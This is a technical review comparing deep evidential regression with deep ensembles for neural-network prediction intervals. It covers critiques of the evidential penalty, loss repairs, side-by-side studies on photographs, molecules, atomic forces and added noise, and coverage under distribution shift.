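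For the toy curve, Jürgens and colleagues approximated the reference with 100 simulated training sets at each of three sizes: 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The evidential networks' predicted means closely matched the reference, but their epistemic uncertainty didn't, with or without a penalty. The learned parameters also varied widely across 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 points from different random starts.

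Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget". Minimizing a loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimizing the loss alone while keeping the penalty, summed over the training points, within a limit that λ determines. The choice of λ therefore fixes the total epistemic uncertainty, and training can only distribute it among the points. Because the penalty discourages low uncertainty, the limit acts as a minimum, although they describe the budget as one that can't be exceeded. Either way, the total depends on the user's choice of λ, not on the number of observations.

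The theorem behind this states only that for any data there is some λ and some input at which the evidential distribution differs from the reference, so a well-chosen λ could still come close at most inputs. In a classification experiment, however, none of the six values of λ tested between 0 and 0.5 brought the two distributions close together. The budget argument and the regression test used a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, instead of Amini and colleagues' penalty based on errors. The regression test is therefore only indirect evidence about the original method, but the proof that the likelihood can't determine the split applies to that method fully.

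One response is to give up the Bayesian interpretation and judge the outputs by their results. *ELECTRIC* (2026), which uses evidential learning to reconstruct CT scans, notes that the four parameters need not be an exact posterior and that their usefulness has to be validated, among other things through calibration. It also describes a version in which the network outputs a count n, an average and a measure of scatter, and standard Bayesian formulas then combine these with a prior. The predicted value, for example, becomes

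γ = (ν₀γ₀ + nȳ)/(ν₀ + n),

where γ₀ and ν₀ belong to the prior and ȳ is the average. This makes the parameters consistent with one another. But n is still a network output, so the formula can't guarantee that it reflects the number of relevant training examples.

### When a ranking is enough

Both groups of critics accept that evidential uncertainty can be useful even when its size is wrong. Jürgens and colleagues note that active learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs require only a ranking. If a chemist can run only 100 new reference calculations, it makes no difference whether the 100 most uncertain molecules have standard deviations of 0.2 or 2 eV. Meinert and colleagues add that the exact value matters less if a person takes over the decision whenever uncertainty is high. They consider evidential regression highly valuable for such uses, partly because it needs no examples of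 unfamiliar data during training.

A prediction interval also needs the right scale, which held-out data can supply if the ranking is good. But noise can distort the ranking too, because the penalty uses the raw error and therefore pushes ν down wherever the observations are noisy, even if the network has learned the mean there perfectly.

Meinert and colleagues showed this with a target that was 0 everywhere except for a very narrow pulse of height 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the pulse's centre and 0.1 to the right. The network couldn't fit the pulse, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and similar on both sides. With the original penalty, the estimate was lopsided because it included part of the noise. When they divided each error by the predicted width before applying the penalty, the estimate became roughly symmetrical. This change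 made no significant difference on the toy curve, where the noise is the same everywhere.

Amini and colleagues had also used a standardised error in one supplementary experiment, on data that was noisiest in the middle of the training range, and reported that it separated the two uncertainties. Dividing by the width also makes the penalty independent of the target's units. But it doesn't determine the split between ν and β, and Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes don't fundamentally fix the method.

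### Repairs to training

Two papers from the 2024 AAAI conference, a large meeting on artificial intelligence, address a different problem: an evidential network can stop learning from some of its training examples. Wu and colleagues trace this to a small ν, which they call evidence contraction. The slope of the likelihood part of the loss with respect to the prediction γ is

−(2α + 1)(y − γ)ν / ((y − γ)²ν + 2β(1 + ν)).

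If ν approaches zero while β stays the same, this slope vanishes, so training no longer corrects the network's prediction. On difficult examples, the network can lower its loss by raising the uncertainty instead of reducing the error.

A small ν alone doesn't cause this, however. Dividing the top and bottom of the expression by ν gives

−(2α + 1)(y − γ) / ((y − γ)² + 2αw²),

so the slope disappears only if w becomes very large. Along the path that Meinert and colleagues describe, β falls together with ν and w stays at 3. For an error of 3 and α = 2, the slope then has a size of 0.33 in all three rows of the earlier table. Evidence contraction is therefore a problem of intervals that have already become much too wide.

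Wu and colleagues add a term to the loss, the squared error divided by the total variance. They hold the variance fixed when calculating the term's slope, so the term changes only the prediction. They say this guarantees that the prediction receives a correction. But if ν approaches zero while β stays the same, the new slope also shrinks in proportion to ν, so the term makes the correction larger but doesn't stop it from vanishing.

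It did improve accuracy. The root-mean-square error fell from 3.06 to 2.67 on the Boston housing data and from 4.23 to 3.02 on the power plant data, though only from 5.85 to 5.82 on the concrete data. The effect on calibration was less clear. The calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.14 and from 0.08 to 0.05 on two data sets about how strongly drugs bind to proteins, but rose from 0.09 to 0.11 on a data set of film reviews. These differences are about the size of the reported variation or smaller, and they don't show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow.

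Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, focus on α, which the network computes as 1 plus the softplus of a raw output. Softplus is almost flat when that output is very negative, so once α is close to 1, the loss can hardly change it and the variance stays very large. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) fixes a similar vanishing gradient in evidential classifiers.

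Ye and colleagues add a term that pushes up the raw output behind α. The push is proportional to the error and doesn't fade as α approaches 1. On the toy curve, they deliberately started some networks with α close to 1. Networks trained with the original method stayed there and predicted very high uncertainty for the whole data set, while those trained with the modified method recovered. They also report better uncertainty estimates from normal starting points. These tests show that a network can get stuck, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

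α can also be close to 1 for reasons other than vanishing slopes. When λ times the average error exceeds 0.104, the original loss reaches its minimum in the limit α → 1, so a better optimiser would get there sooner. The new term helps here too, because it counteracts the original penalty on α. Both terms grow with the error, so the result depends on their relative weights. If the new weight is larger than λ, nothing in the loss stops α from growing, and the Student-t approaches a Gaussian. This gives a better interval for Gaussian noise, but α no longer measures evidence, because the largest errors now increase it the most.

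## Ensembles and evidential networks tested side by side

The common verdict is easiest to judge from studies that ran both methods on the same data. Five such studies used photographs, alloys, forces between atoms, simulated noise and drug-like molecules, and several of their results contradict the verdict. In the alloy study by Gruich and colleagues, for example, both methods' intervals were mostly too narrow.

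### Distances in photographs

Amini and colleagues trained networks to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph of a room, using more than 27,000 pairs of photographs and distance maps. Each member of their ensemble output one value per pixel and no noise variance, so the ensemble's intervals depended only on the spread of its members' predictions. The evidential network's intervals used its epistemic variance, with λ = 0.1. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the predictions change.

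Both of the smaller errors are modest. If they are the average gap between a central calibration curve and the diagonal, and every width was wrong by the same factor, then the ensemble's intervals were either 16% too wide or 14% too narrow, and the evidential ones were either 11% too wide or 10% too narrow. But the curves follow Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's procedure, which is one-sided in its standard version. One-sided curves show only half the gap that central curves do, so the widths may have been wrong by about twice as much.

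The remark that ensembles occasionally overestimate uncertainty accompanies a set of example images, not the calibration curves, so it is weak evidence about the average width of the ensemble's intervals.

The comparison also gives the evidential network an advantage. Both uncertainties are called epistemic, but when Meinert and colleagues repeated this task, the evidential network's uncertainty was nearly as large as the width of its whole predicted distribution. It could therefore cover noise in the distance maps, such as errors around mirrors and dark corners, which the ensemble's spread leaves out.

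Neither method seems to have given intervals of the right width at individual pixels. The average negative log-likelihood was −1.13 for the evidential network and −1.08 for an ensemble of five, and their root-mean-square errors were 0.024 and 0.023. A Gaussian whose standard deviation equaled the evidential network's error at every pixel would have scored better, at about −2.3. If the large variation reported around that error is between images, the score would still be about −1.8. Assuming that the errors and likelihoods use the same scale, some pixels must have had intervals far too narrow or far too wide, even though coverage was nearly right on average.

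Amini and colleagues also compared evidential networks with mean-variance ensembles on nine benchmarks, using the likelihoods that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had published. The evidential networks had the better average score on seven, but the difference was many times the standard error only on the protein data, where they scored 2.63 against the ensemble's 2.83 (lower is better). On the power plant data, the ensemble scored 2.79 and the evidential network 2.81. Once the ensemble includes a noise variance, the two methods differ little on these benchmarks, at least by this measure.

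### Forces on atoms

Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, compared the methods on networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. They measured uncertainty in the forces. Their ensembles had five networks, or four for the largest data set, trained on absolute error without a noise variance. The evidential networks used λ = 0.2 and the epistemic variance.

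The first data set contained ten small organic molecules. For each molecule, the researchers used 1,000 geometries for training and validation and another 1,000 for testing, all from the same simulation, so the test data resembled the training data. The evidential networks did best on three of four metrics. One was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a large error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen case with a small error. The evidential networks averaged 0.854 and the ensembles 0.801, while chance would give 0.5. The evidential networks scored higher on nine of the ten molecules.

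This success is weak evidence about interval widths. The ROC area and the rank correlation, on which the evidential networks also led, depend only on the order of the uncertainties. Their third lead was on a "calibrated" likelihood, which Tan and colleagues compute after replacing each uncertainty U with aU + b, choosing a and b on validation data. Only the miscalibration area tested the widths as the networks had produced them, and the evidential networks did not lead on that metric.

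The evidential variances ranged over eight orders of magnitude, so the widest intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the narrowest. Typical force errors can hardly differ that much between atoms in small molecules, so many intervals must have been far too narrow or far too wide. In some molecules the uncertainty depended strongly on the type of atom, mainly through α, but Tan and colleagues found no corresponding pattern in the forces or their errors. They could not find a definite reason but suspect the complicated loss function.

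The strength of the penalty can explain the extreme values, but not why they depended on the type of atom. For Gaussian errors, α falls to its lower limit of 1 once λ times the average absolute error exceeds about 0.104. In the same study, networks trained on ammonia had average force errors of around 1 kcal/mol/Å on geometries within the energy range of the training data. With λ = 0.2, the product is 0.2, about twice the threshold. Unless errors on the training points were less than about half as large, the penalty would have pushed α towards 1. The epistemic variance has α − 1 in its denominator, so when α is close to 1, tiny differences in α can change the variance by orders of magnitude. Tan and colleagues report that α − 1, ν and β all approached zero during training.

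A Student-t interval would probably have varied less, because its width doesn't contain the factor 1/(α − 1). The variation of eight orders of magnitude is therefore a result for one variance formula at one strong setting of λ.

The ranking changed on ammonia, where the ensemble did better than the evidential network on all four metrics. The training and validation data consisted of 78 geometries with energies of up to 5 kcal/mol, while the 129 test geometries ranged up to 70 kcal/mol. Despite its better scores, the ensemble's intervals were probably still much too narrow, judging by its errors in the forces. The root-mean-square error was 83.6 kcal/mol/Å for the ensemble and 86.6 for a single network trained with the same kind of loss. If that network was typical of the ensemble's members, averaging reduced the error by only 3.5%, and the members' predictions had a standard deviation of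 between a quarter and a third of the ensemble's error.

Tan and colleagues also used the networks to run simulations, which fail if the predicted forces drive atoms apart or into each other. At first, 50% of the ammonia simulations remained stable with the ensemble, compared with 42% with the evidential network. The researchers then gave each method new training geometries where its uncertainty was high. Both methods became more stable, but only the ensemble accurately predicted the energy needed to turn an ammonia molecule inside out. On silica glass, geometries chosen using the evidential network's uncertainty did not improve stability, while those chosen using the ensemble's improved it greatly in the first round, although some of that gain disappeared in the second.

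These results are evidence that ensembles generalized better. They don't show which method's intervals had the right width, because the simulations depend on the accuracy of the forces, and the choice of new geometries depends mainly on how the uncertainties rank.

### Noise of a known size

The true noise in most data sets is unknown, so Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added Gaussian noise themselves in *DeepUQ*. The two tasks were to predict points on a line and the total brightness of simulated 32 × 32 pixel galaxy images. For each task, they added noise to either the input or the target, at three levels chosen to give the target an uncertainty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. This made twelve experiments for each method.

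Each ensemble had ten mean-variance networks, and the researchers averaged the predicted noise variances without adding the spread of the predicted means. They weighted each training point's loss by its predicted standard deviation, which helps keep a network from raising the variance instead of improving a poor prediction. For the evidential networks, they used λ = 0.01 and took w, the width of the Student-t distribution, as the noise estimate. The experiments therefore test aleatoric uncertainty, not complete prediction intervals.

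By the study's criterion, seven of the twelve ensemble experiments were calibrated, compared with two of the twelve evidential ones. The evidential networks mostly overestimated the low noise and underestimated the medium and high noise. On the line, the ensembles slightly overestimated the low noise and were calibrated at the medium and high levels. Nevin and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which an evidential network was well calibrated on simple data but underestimated the noise on images.

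The criterion is a poor guide to coverage, however. It requires the average predicted noise to be within one standard deviation of the true noise, using the standard deviation of the predictions across test cases. Suppose the true noise is 0.1. A network whose predictions average 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.001 fails, although its 90% intervals would cover 89% of observations. A network whose predictions average 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.02 passes, although 90% intervals based on its average prediction would cover only 86%.

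The networks' actual errors are another difficulty. The table shows their root-mean-square errors on the validation data, calculated from the published squared errors. Rounding makes the low-noise values approximate.

| Experiment | True uncertainty by the study's definition | Ensemble error | Evidential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, noisy target | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Line, noisy input | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
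| Images, noisy target | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Images, noisy input | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Line, noisy target | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Line, noisy input | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Images, noisy target | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
| Images, noisy input | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

With strong noise in the images, both methods made much smaller errors than the supposed true uncertainty of 0.1. That figure is the error from adding up 1,024 noisy pixels. A network that has learned what the simulated galaxies look like can be more accurate, because it can discount patterns that no such galaxy would produce. An uncertainty estimate of about 0.065 would give the evidential network intervals of the right width, but it would count as a 35% underestimate in the study. Both methods seemed least calibrated in this experiment, but some of that miscalibration may be an error in the reference value.

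At low noise, the networks' own errors sometimes exceed the added noise. The ensemble's error on images with noisy targets was 0.024, more than twice the noise of 0.01. A predicted standard deviation of 0.024 would overestimate the noise but give a prediction interval of the right width.

For the evidential networks, the choice of w can explain some of the underestimation at higher noise. The penalty in this study divides each error by w, as Meinert and colleagues proposed, so its effect doesn't depend on the size of the noise. With λ = 0.01, plentiful data and Gaussian noise, the loss is lowest when α is about 3 and w is about 11% below the true noise. A 90% Gaussian interval based on w is then too narrow, covering 86% of observations. The same network's combined standard deviation is 9% too large, so an interval based on it is too wide, covering 93%.

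The loss reported for the line with noisy targets and high noise is consistent with a small error like this. A Gaussian with a width equal to the network's actual error would have a likelihood loss of −0.899, and the evidential network's total loss was −0.873. Even if the penalty contributed nothing to the difference, widths that were all about 15% too small would explain it. The description "two of twelve calibrated" makes the error seem larger than this, at least in that experiment.

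### Molecules with intervals that cover half of what they should

Evidential networks can also be severely overconfident. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* reports results on 16 data sets, with λ = 0.01 and five training runs for each. On three of them, the 90% intervals covered only 41% to 53% of the true values. The properties being predicted were how strongly molecules inhibit an enzyme, how strongly they block an ion channel in the heart, and how acidic they are. These three data sets contained between about 2,000 and 8,700 molecules each, so the problem wasn't limited to tiny data sets.

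If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals with 41% coverage were about a third of the correct width, and those with 53% coverage were 44% of it. The paper describes evidential models as well calibrated when their 90% intervals have at least 70% coverage, but under the same assumption, intervals with 70% coverage are 37% too narrow.

Dropout did worse, with coverage between 9% and 72%. The evidential networks were better calibrated than dropout on 13 of the 16 data sets, but this does not show that they are better calibrated than a deep ensemble that includes a noise variance.

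One possible cause of the shortfall is the choice of variance. The paper corrects each prediction by combining it with the measured properties of similar training molecules, and this correction starts from the epistemic variance alone. The paper also states that the corrected intervals are always narrower than the originals because their variance is smaller than this starting value, which suggests that the original intervals also used only the epistemic variance. If so, a ν between about 4 and 8 would explain the entire shortfall, since the full variance is 1 + ν times the epistemic variance.

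The scale of the targets may also have contributed. The published materials include normalization statistics for each data set, so the networks probably learned to predict rescaled properties. If the typical error is well below 1, λ = 0.01 widens the intervals by only a few percent, which is too little to make up for serious overfitting. On the toy curve, it widened them by at least 20%. The paper says that a larger λ corrects the overconfidence, but its experiments used a fixed λ so that results would be comparable across data sets, and the 41% therefore comes from an untuned network.

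### Which disagreements the recipes explain

Most of these studies tested one or both methods with only part of the variance that a prediction interval needs. The photograph, force and alloy studies compared an ensemble's spread with an evidential network's epistemic variance. Both are called epistemic uncertainty, although they measure different things. The noise study left out the spread and used w, a width that the other studies didn't test, so its results can't confirm or refute theirs.

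The penalty, which pushes intervals to be wider, also differed in strength far more than the values of λ suggest. The product of λ and the average error was at most 0.0024 for the photographs but probably around 0.2 for the forces, an almost hundredfold difference between two methods that are both called "deep evidential regression". This is consistent with the small calibration error in the photograph study and the variances spread over eight orders of magnitude in the force study.

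In evidential regression, the same λ gave much better coverage on some molecular data sets than on others, and neither the amount of data nor the choice of variance obviously explains the difference. It is also unclear why so many of the evidential intervals in the alloy study were too narrow. Garain and colleagues call their uncorrected ensembles underconfident, whereas Kahle and Zipoli found ensembles overconfident on similar quantum-mechanical data. The unfamiliar geometries in Kahle and Zipoli's tests probably account for part of that difference, though the two studies also used different molecules and networks.

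A fairer test would use the same network design for both methods, add the noise variance to the ensemble's spread, take the evidential intervals from the full Student-t distribution, and report coverage for several values of λ. The benchmark likelihoods in Amini and colleagues come closest to a comparison of the full predicted distributions. They differ little between the two methods on most data sets, but they don't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

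The table lists what each study compared. The direction for the ammonia ensemble is the estimate from force errors given above.

| Study and data | Ensemble uncertainty | Evidential uncertainty | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues, distances in photographs | Spread only | Epistemic, λ = 0.1 | Calibration error 0.048 for the ensemble, 0.033 for the evidential network | Ensemble occasionally too wide |
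| Tan and colleagues, ten organic molecules | Spread of five networks | Epistemic, λ = 0.2 | ROC area 0.801 for the ensemble, 0.854 for the evidential network | Evidential widths differ by a factor of about 10,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, ammonia | Spread of five networks | Epistemic, λ = 0.2 | Ensemble better on all four metrics | Ensemble probably much too narrow |
| Nevin and colleagues, added noise | Average noise variance of ten networks | w, λ = 0.01 with standardised errors | 7 of 12 ensemble and 2 of 12 evidential experiments calibrated | Evidential estimates mostly too high at low noise, too low at medium and high noise |
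| Gruich and colleagues, alloy surfaces | Spread of five networks, each trained on a different fifth of the data | Epistemic, λ = 0.05 | Root-mean-square predicted deviation 0.168 eV for the ensemble, 0.780 eV for the evidential network | Both mostly too narrow |
| *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, drug-like molecules | Five networks trained on squared error | Probably epistemic, λ = 0.01 | Evidential 90% intervals covered 41% to 53% on three data sets | Evidential much too narrow on those three |

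## Testing intervals on data unlike the training data

Researchers usually set aside a random part of a data set for testing, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In practice, the model may be applied to a new hospital, a new country or a new class of molecule. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and intervals with good coverage on familiar data can have very poor coverage under it.

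### Why good coverage doesn't carry over

Coverage on a test set is an average. If c(x) is the coverage at input x and p(x) describes how often that input occurs, then

coverage = ∫ c(x) p(x) dx.

The simplest shift changes only the proportions of different kinds of cases. The earlier model's 90% intervals cover 81% of the true values in one half of the cases and 99% in the other. If nine in ten new cases resemble the first half, overall coverage falls from 90% to 83%, although the model would give any case the same interval as before.

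New data may also contain inputs unlike any in the training data. A test set that resembles the training data has no such inputs, so it gives no information about c(x) there. The relation between input and target can also change. If a new laboratory's instrument reads 5% too high, every prediction has an error that could not have been detected in the old data.

### Building a shifted test

One kind of test gradually distorts ordinary test cases, for example by blurring photographs, and keeps the true answers. It shows how quickly coverage falls and leaves little doubt about the cause, but the distortions may not resemble anything the model will meet in use. The alternative is to hold out data from a real place, period or population. This is more realistic, but several things change at once, by amounts nobody controls. A large number of cases can also mislead, because two thousand images from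 one new hospital give a precise estimate of coverage there but little information about coverage at other hospitals.

Either test needs a comparison test set that resembles the training data. It also helps to correct the interval widths on held-out data of the same kind first, so that any later loss of coverage comes from the shift. Reporting the prediction error as well shows whether the shift made the model's predictions less accurate.

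### Corrupted images, text and advertisements

The best-known study of this kind is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). It covers classification, where a model gives each possible category a probability. The researchers trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on rotated or moved digits. They corrupted images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories) in 16 ways, at five strengths each. They replaced a growing share of the categorical entries in Criteo, a set of 37 million records of online advertisements, with random ones. They also used newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA, with some topics and some bacteria left out of training.

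The comparison included a single network, ensembles of ten networks, dropout, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to a network's final layer. It also included temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence using held-out data similar to the training data.

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its chosen category and how often that category is right. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error over all the shifted versions of each data set.

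| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.064, 0.187 | – | 0.254, 0.254 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the ensemble's confidence was wrong by an average of at least 11 percentage points. For the single network, the figure was 29 points. The ensemble's advantage was largest under severe corruption, but dropout did slightly better at the median on CIFAR-10. On Criteo, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although it usually had the better Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Variational inference performed best on MNIST but was hard to train on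 larger problems.

Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve results under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from having more parameters. Five networks gave most of the gain, though ensembles of up to 50 did somewhat better.

The calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but other results suggest overconfidence. Most methods still gave high-confidence answers on images unrelated to the digits. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

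In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of classifiers performed best under shift, but their calibration worsened too. This is evidence that models in general become overconfident under shift, not that ensembles are more overconfident than other methods. The study tested no regression intervals and no evidential regression. Because an ensemble of classifiers averages probabilities, the results also can't show whether a regression ensemble should use only the spread of its members' predictions or add a noise variance.

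### The same predictions as sets of labels

Kompa and colleagues, whose regression intervals from ensembles had too little coverage even on data like the training data, reanalysed the image predictions as prediction sets. A 95% prediction set is the smallest group of categories whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The set's size corresponds to an interval's width, and coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true category.

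| Data and method | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, shifted | Set size, familiar | Set size, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotated, single network | 99.7% | 47% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| MNIST rotated, ensemble | 99.8% | 52% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| MNIST rotated, variational | 99.97% | 71% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, single network | 96% | 82% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, ensemble | 99% | 91% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
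| CIFAR-10 corrupted, variational | 98% | 88% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet corrupted, single network | 95% | 85% | 11 | 81 |
| ImageNet corrupted, ensemble | 97% | 92% | 13 | 105 |

The sets grew under shift, but too little. On ImageNet, the ensemble's sets became eight times as large, but their coverage still fell below 95%. Temperature scaling produced sets of the same average size that covered only 88%, so the ensemble's sets included the correct category more often without being larger.

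The rotated digits are an extreme test because the angles go up to 180 degrees, where a 6 looks like a 9. Some of the lost coverage therefore reflects images whose original label is no longer recoverable. Variational inference had the highest coverage on the rotated digits, but its sets contained almost half of the ten possible answers. The ensemble's coverage stayed above 95% at every distance, however, when the CIFAR-10 photographs were only moved sideways, with the pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other.

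### Regression intervals on shifted images

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) provides the most useful evidence for regression. It uses eight data sets in which a network predicts one number from an image, plus four more versions of the two synthetic ones, for a total of twelve. The training sets contained between 6,592 and 20,614 images, and each ensemble had five networks.

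They first corrected every method on held-out images from the training source, moving both ends of all intervals by the same amount until exactly 90% of the true values fell inside. The table therefore shows what happened to intervals that started with the right coverage. For the spread-only ensemble, the correction also adds a constant allowance for the noise the spread omits.

| Predicted quantity | Change in the test data | Spread-only ensemble | Mean-variance ensemble | Single mean-variance network |
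|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Number of cells | Half of the counts beyond the training range | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Number of cells | Half of the counts in a gap in the training range | 68% | 71% | 66% |
| Angle of a chair | None | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Angle of a chair | A third of the angles beyond the training range | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Angle of a chair | A third of the angles in a gap in the training range | 75% | 73% | 69% |
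| Wealth of an area seen from space | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Filled instead of contracted | 71% | 80% | 73% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans, chosen at random | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals or institutions | 81% | 55% | 59% |
| Area of buildings | Rural Austria instead of two American cities | 77% | 81% | 70% |

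None of the intervals reached 90% coverage on the six real data sets. Average coverage was 80% for the spread-only ensemble, 79% for the mean-variance ensemble and 76% for the single network. Ensembles therefore helped, but much less than needed to restore the lost coverage. Most of the evaluation was repeated at the 80% and 95% levels, with similar results.

We can estimate coverage on the unfamiliar cases alone in the synthetic tests. In the second row, half of the possible cell counts lie beyond the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% on the familiar half, that half contributes 45 percentage points to overall coverage. The spread-only ensemble's remaining 5 points then mean that it covered only about 10% of the unfamiliar counts, while the mean-variance ensemble covered about 27%. The same calculation for the chairs gives 5% or less beyond the training range. Inside a gap in the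 training range, the two ensembles covered roughly 40% to 50% of the unfamiliar cases.

The intervals thus failed much more often outside the range of the training counts than between them. Networks trained only on counts from 51 to 150 probably predict few numbers outside that range, so all five can give nearly the same wrong count. A prediction of 150 for an image with 200 cells misses by 50, while the spread-only ensemble's intervals were only about 10 cells wide on images like the training data.

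The most surprising result came from the tissue images. On the held-out images, the mean-variance ensemble's intervals were wider on average than the spread-only ensemble's (1,109 pixels against 853), but they covered far fewer of the true values at the new site. Gustafsson and colleagues found no clear explanation. Every method that learned to vary the width by image did worse at the new site than a single fixed width. This suggests that the learned noise level became too low on the unfamiliar slides, though larger prediction errors could also have contributed. Adding a noise variance corrects most of the shortfall on familiar noisy data, but the network predicts that variance, and the prediction can fail on new inputs.

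Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether coverage fell gradually by building five test sets, each with a wider range of cell counts than the last, and a similar series for the chairs. Coverage dropped at each step. Across the twelve data sets, those with a larger rise in prediction error generally had a larger coverage error, though the tissue images were the main exception.

### Ensembles on the WILDS benchmark

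Seligmann and colleagues used signed calibration errors, so their results show whether models were overconfident or underconfident. They tested models on six data sets from WILDS, a collection built around real changes such as new camera locations, later years and different reviewers. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single models. When the single models were already fairly well calibrated, however, the ensembles tended to become underconfident, so distribution shift doesn't always make ensemble intervals too narrow. Averaging has a similar effect on familiar data, where combining calibrated networks makes the variance too large.

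Only one of the six tasks, predicting wealth from satellite images of African countries, was regression. Gustafsson and colleagues took their wealth data from this task. Ensembles were better calibrated on it than most single models, and ensembles whose members already had their own uncertainty estimates generally did better than ordinary deep ensembles. One large regression task is not enough to establish a general ranking.

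Ensembles brought almost no improvement on two text tasks. All the members started from the same pre-trained language model, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect they therefore ended up with nearly the same weights. The robot simulator whose members shared 89% of their parameters had a similar weakness. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks may protect less against shift than one would expect from its number of members, although ensembles did help on the image tasks, which also used pre-trained networks.

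Factors other than the uncertainty method can cause performance to drop under shift. On another set of medical images, Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the drop to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the data.

### Does the uncertainty grow as fast as the error?

Suppose that errors on familiar data have a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts exactly that. After a shift, the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, but the predicted value rises by only 20%, to 1.2. A 90% interval now extends 1.645 × 1.2 = 1.97 to either side, which is 0.99 standard deviations of the new errors, so its coverage is 68%. The intervals are wider than before the shift but still 40% too narrow.

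Even this response requires a large change in the ensemble spread if most of the variance is noise. Suppose the variance of 1 on familiar data consists of 0.9 from noise and 0.1 from spread, and the noise estimate stays the same. Raising the total standard deviation to 1.2 raises the variance to 1.44, so the spread component must grow from 0.1 to 0.54, more than fivefold. To keep coverage at 90%, it would have to reach 3.1, or 31 times its original value. A plot of epistemic uncertainty alone would show a large rise at 0.54, but not that the intervals were still far too narrow.

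The heart data show a gap of this kind. If the errors were Gaussian and all widths were wrong by the same factor, the spread-only ensemble's coverage of 71% means that its errors outgrew its widths by 56%. Under the same assumptions, the mean-variance ensemble's errors outgrew its widths by 30%. The networks were trained on contracted hearts and may have underestimated the larger volumes of filled ones, so part of the gap could come from bias, which wider intervals would cover but not correct.

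A direct check is to divide the root-mean-square error by the root of the mean predicted variance, which should give a ratio near 1. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) did this for temperature predictions from a weather benchmark designed to include shifts. The ratio was closer to 1 for an ensemble of ten models than for a single model. The expected normalised calibration error was 3.55 for the single model and still 1.08 for the ensemble. Intervals that are too wide cannot raise this error above 1, so at least some groups of predictions had errors more than twice as large as predicted. The models were sets of decision trees, so the result is stronger evidence for combining models in general than for deep ensembles in particular.

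### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model can detect unfamiliar inputs if it assigns them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, even if their intervals have the wrong width. The user can then reject the prediction or order a measurement.

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) describes an alarm for a model that replaces a slow physics program. The alarm goes off when the spread of a five-network ensemble exceeds a threshold, usually the 99th percentile of the spread on familiar cases. The physics program handles the cases that set off the alarm, so the relevant coverage is the coverage on the cases the model keeps.

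Gustafsson and colleagues measured this coverage, rejecting images by either ensemble spread or feature density, which measures how common an image's internal representation in the network was among the training images. They set the threshold for each score to accept 95% of the familiar held-out images. The table shows coverage for the mean-variance ensemble, with the share of images kept in brackets.

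| Test data | No rejection | Rejection by spread | Rejection by feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts beyond the training range | 59% | 66% (75%) | 88% (54%) |
| Chair angles beyond the training range | 62% | 75% (77%) | 90% (65%) |
| Filled hearts | 80% | 76% (69%) | 80% (65%) |
| Australian skin lesions | 82% | 82% (78%) | 83% (84%) |
| Cell nuclei at another site | 55% | 56% (95%) | 55% (88%) |
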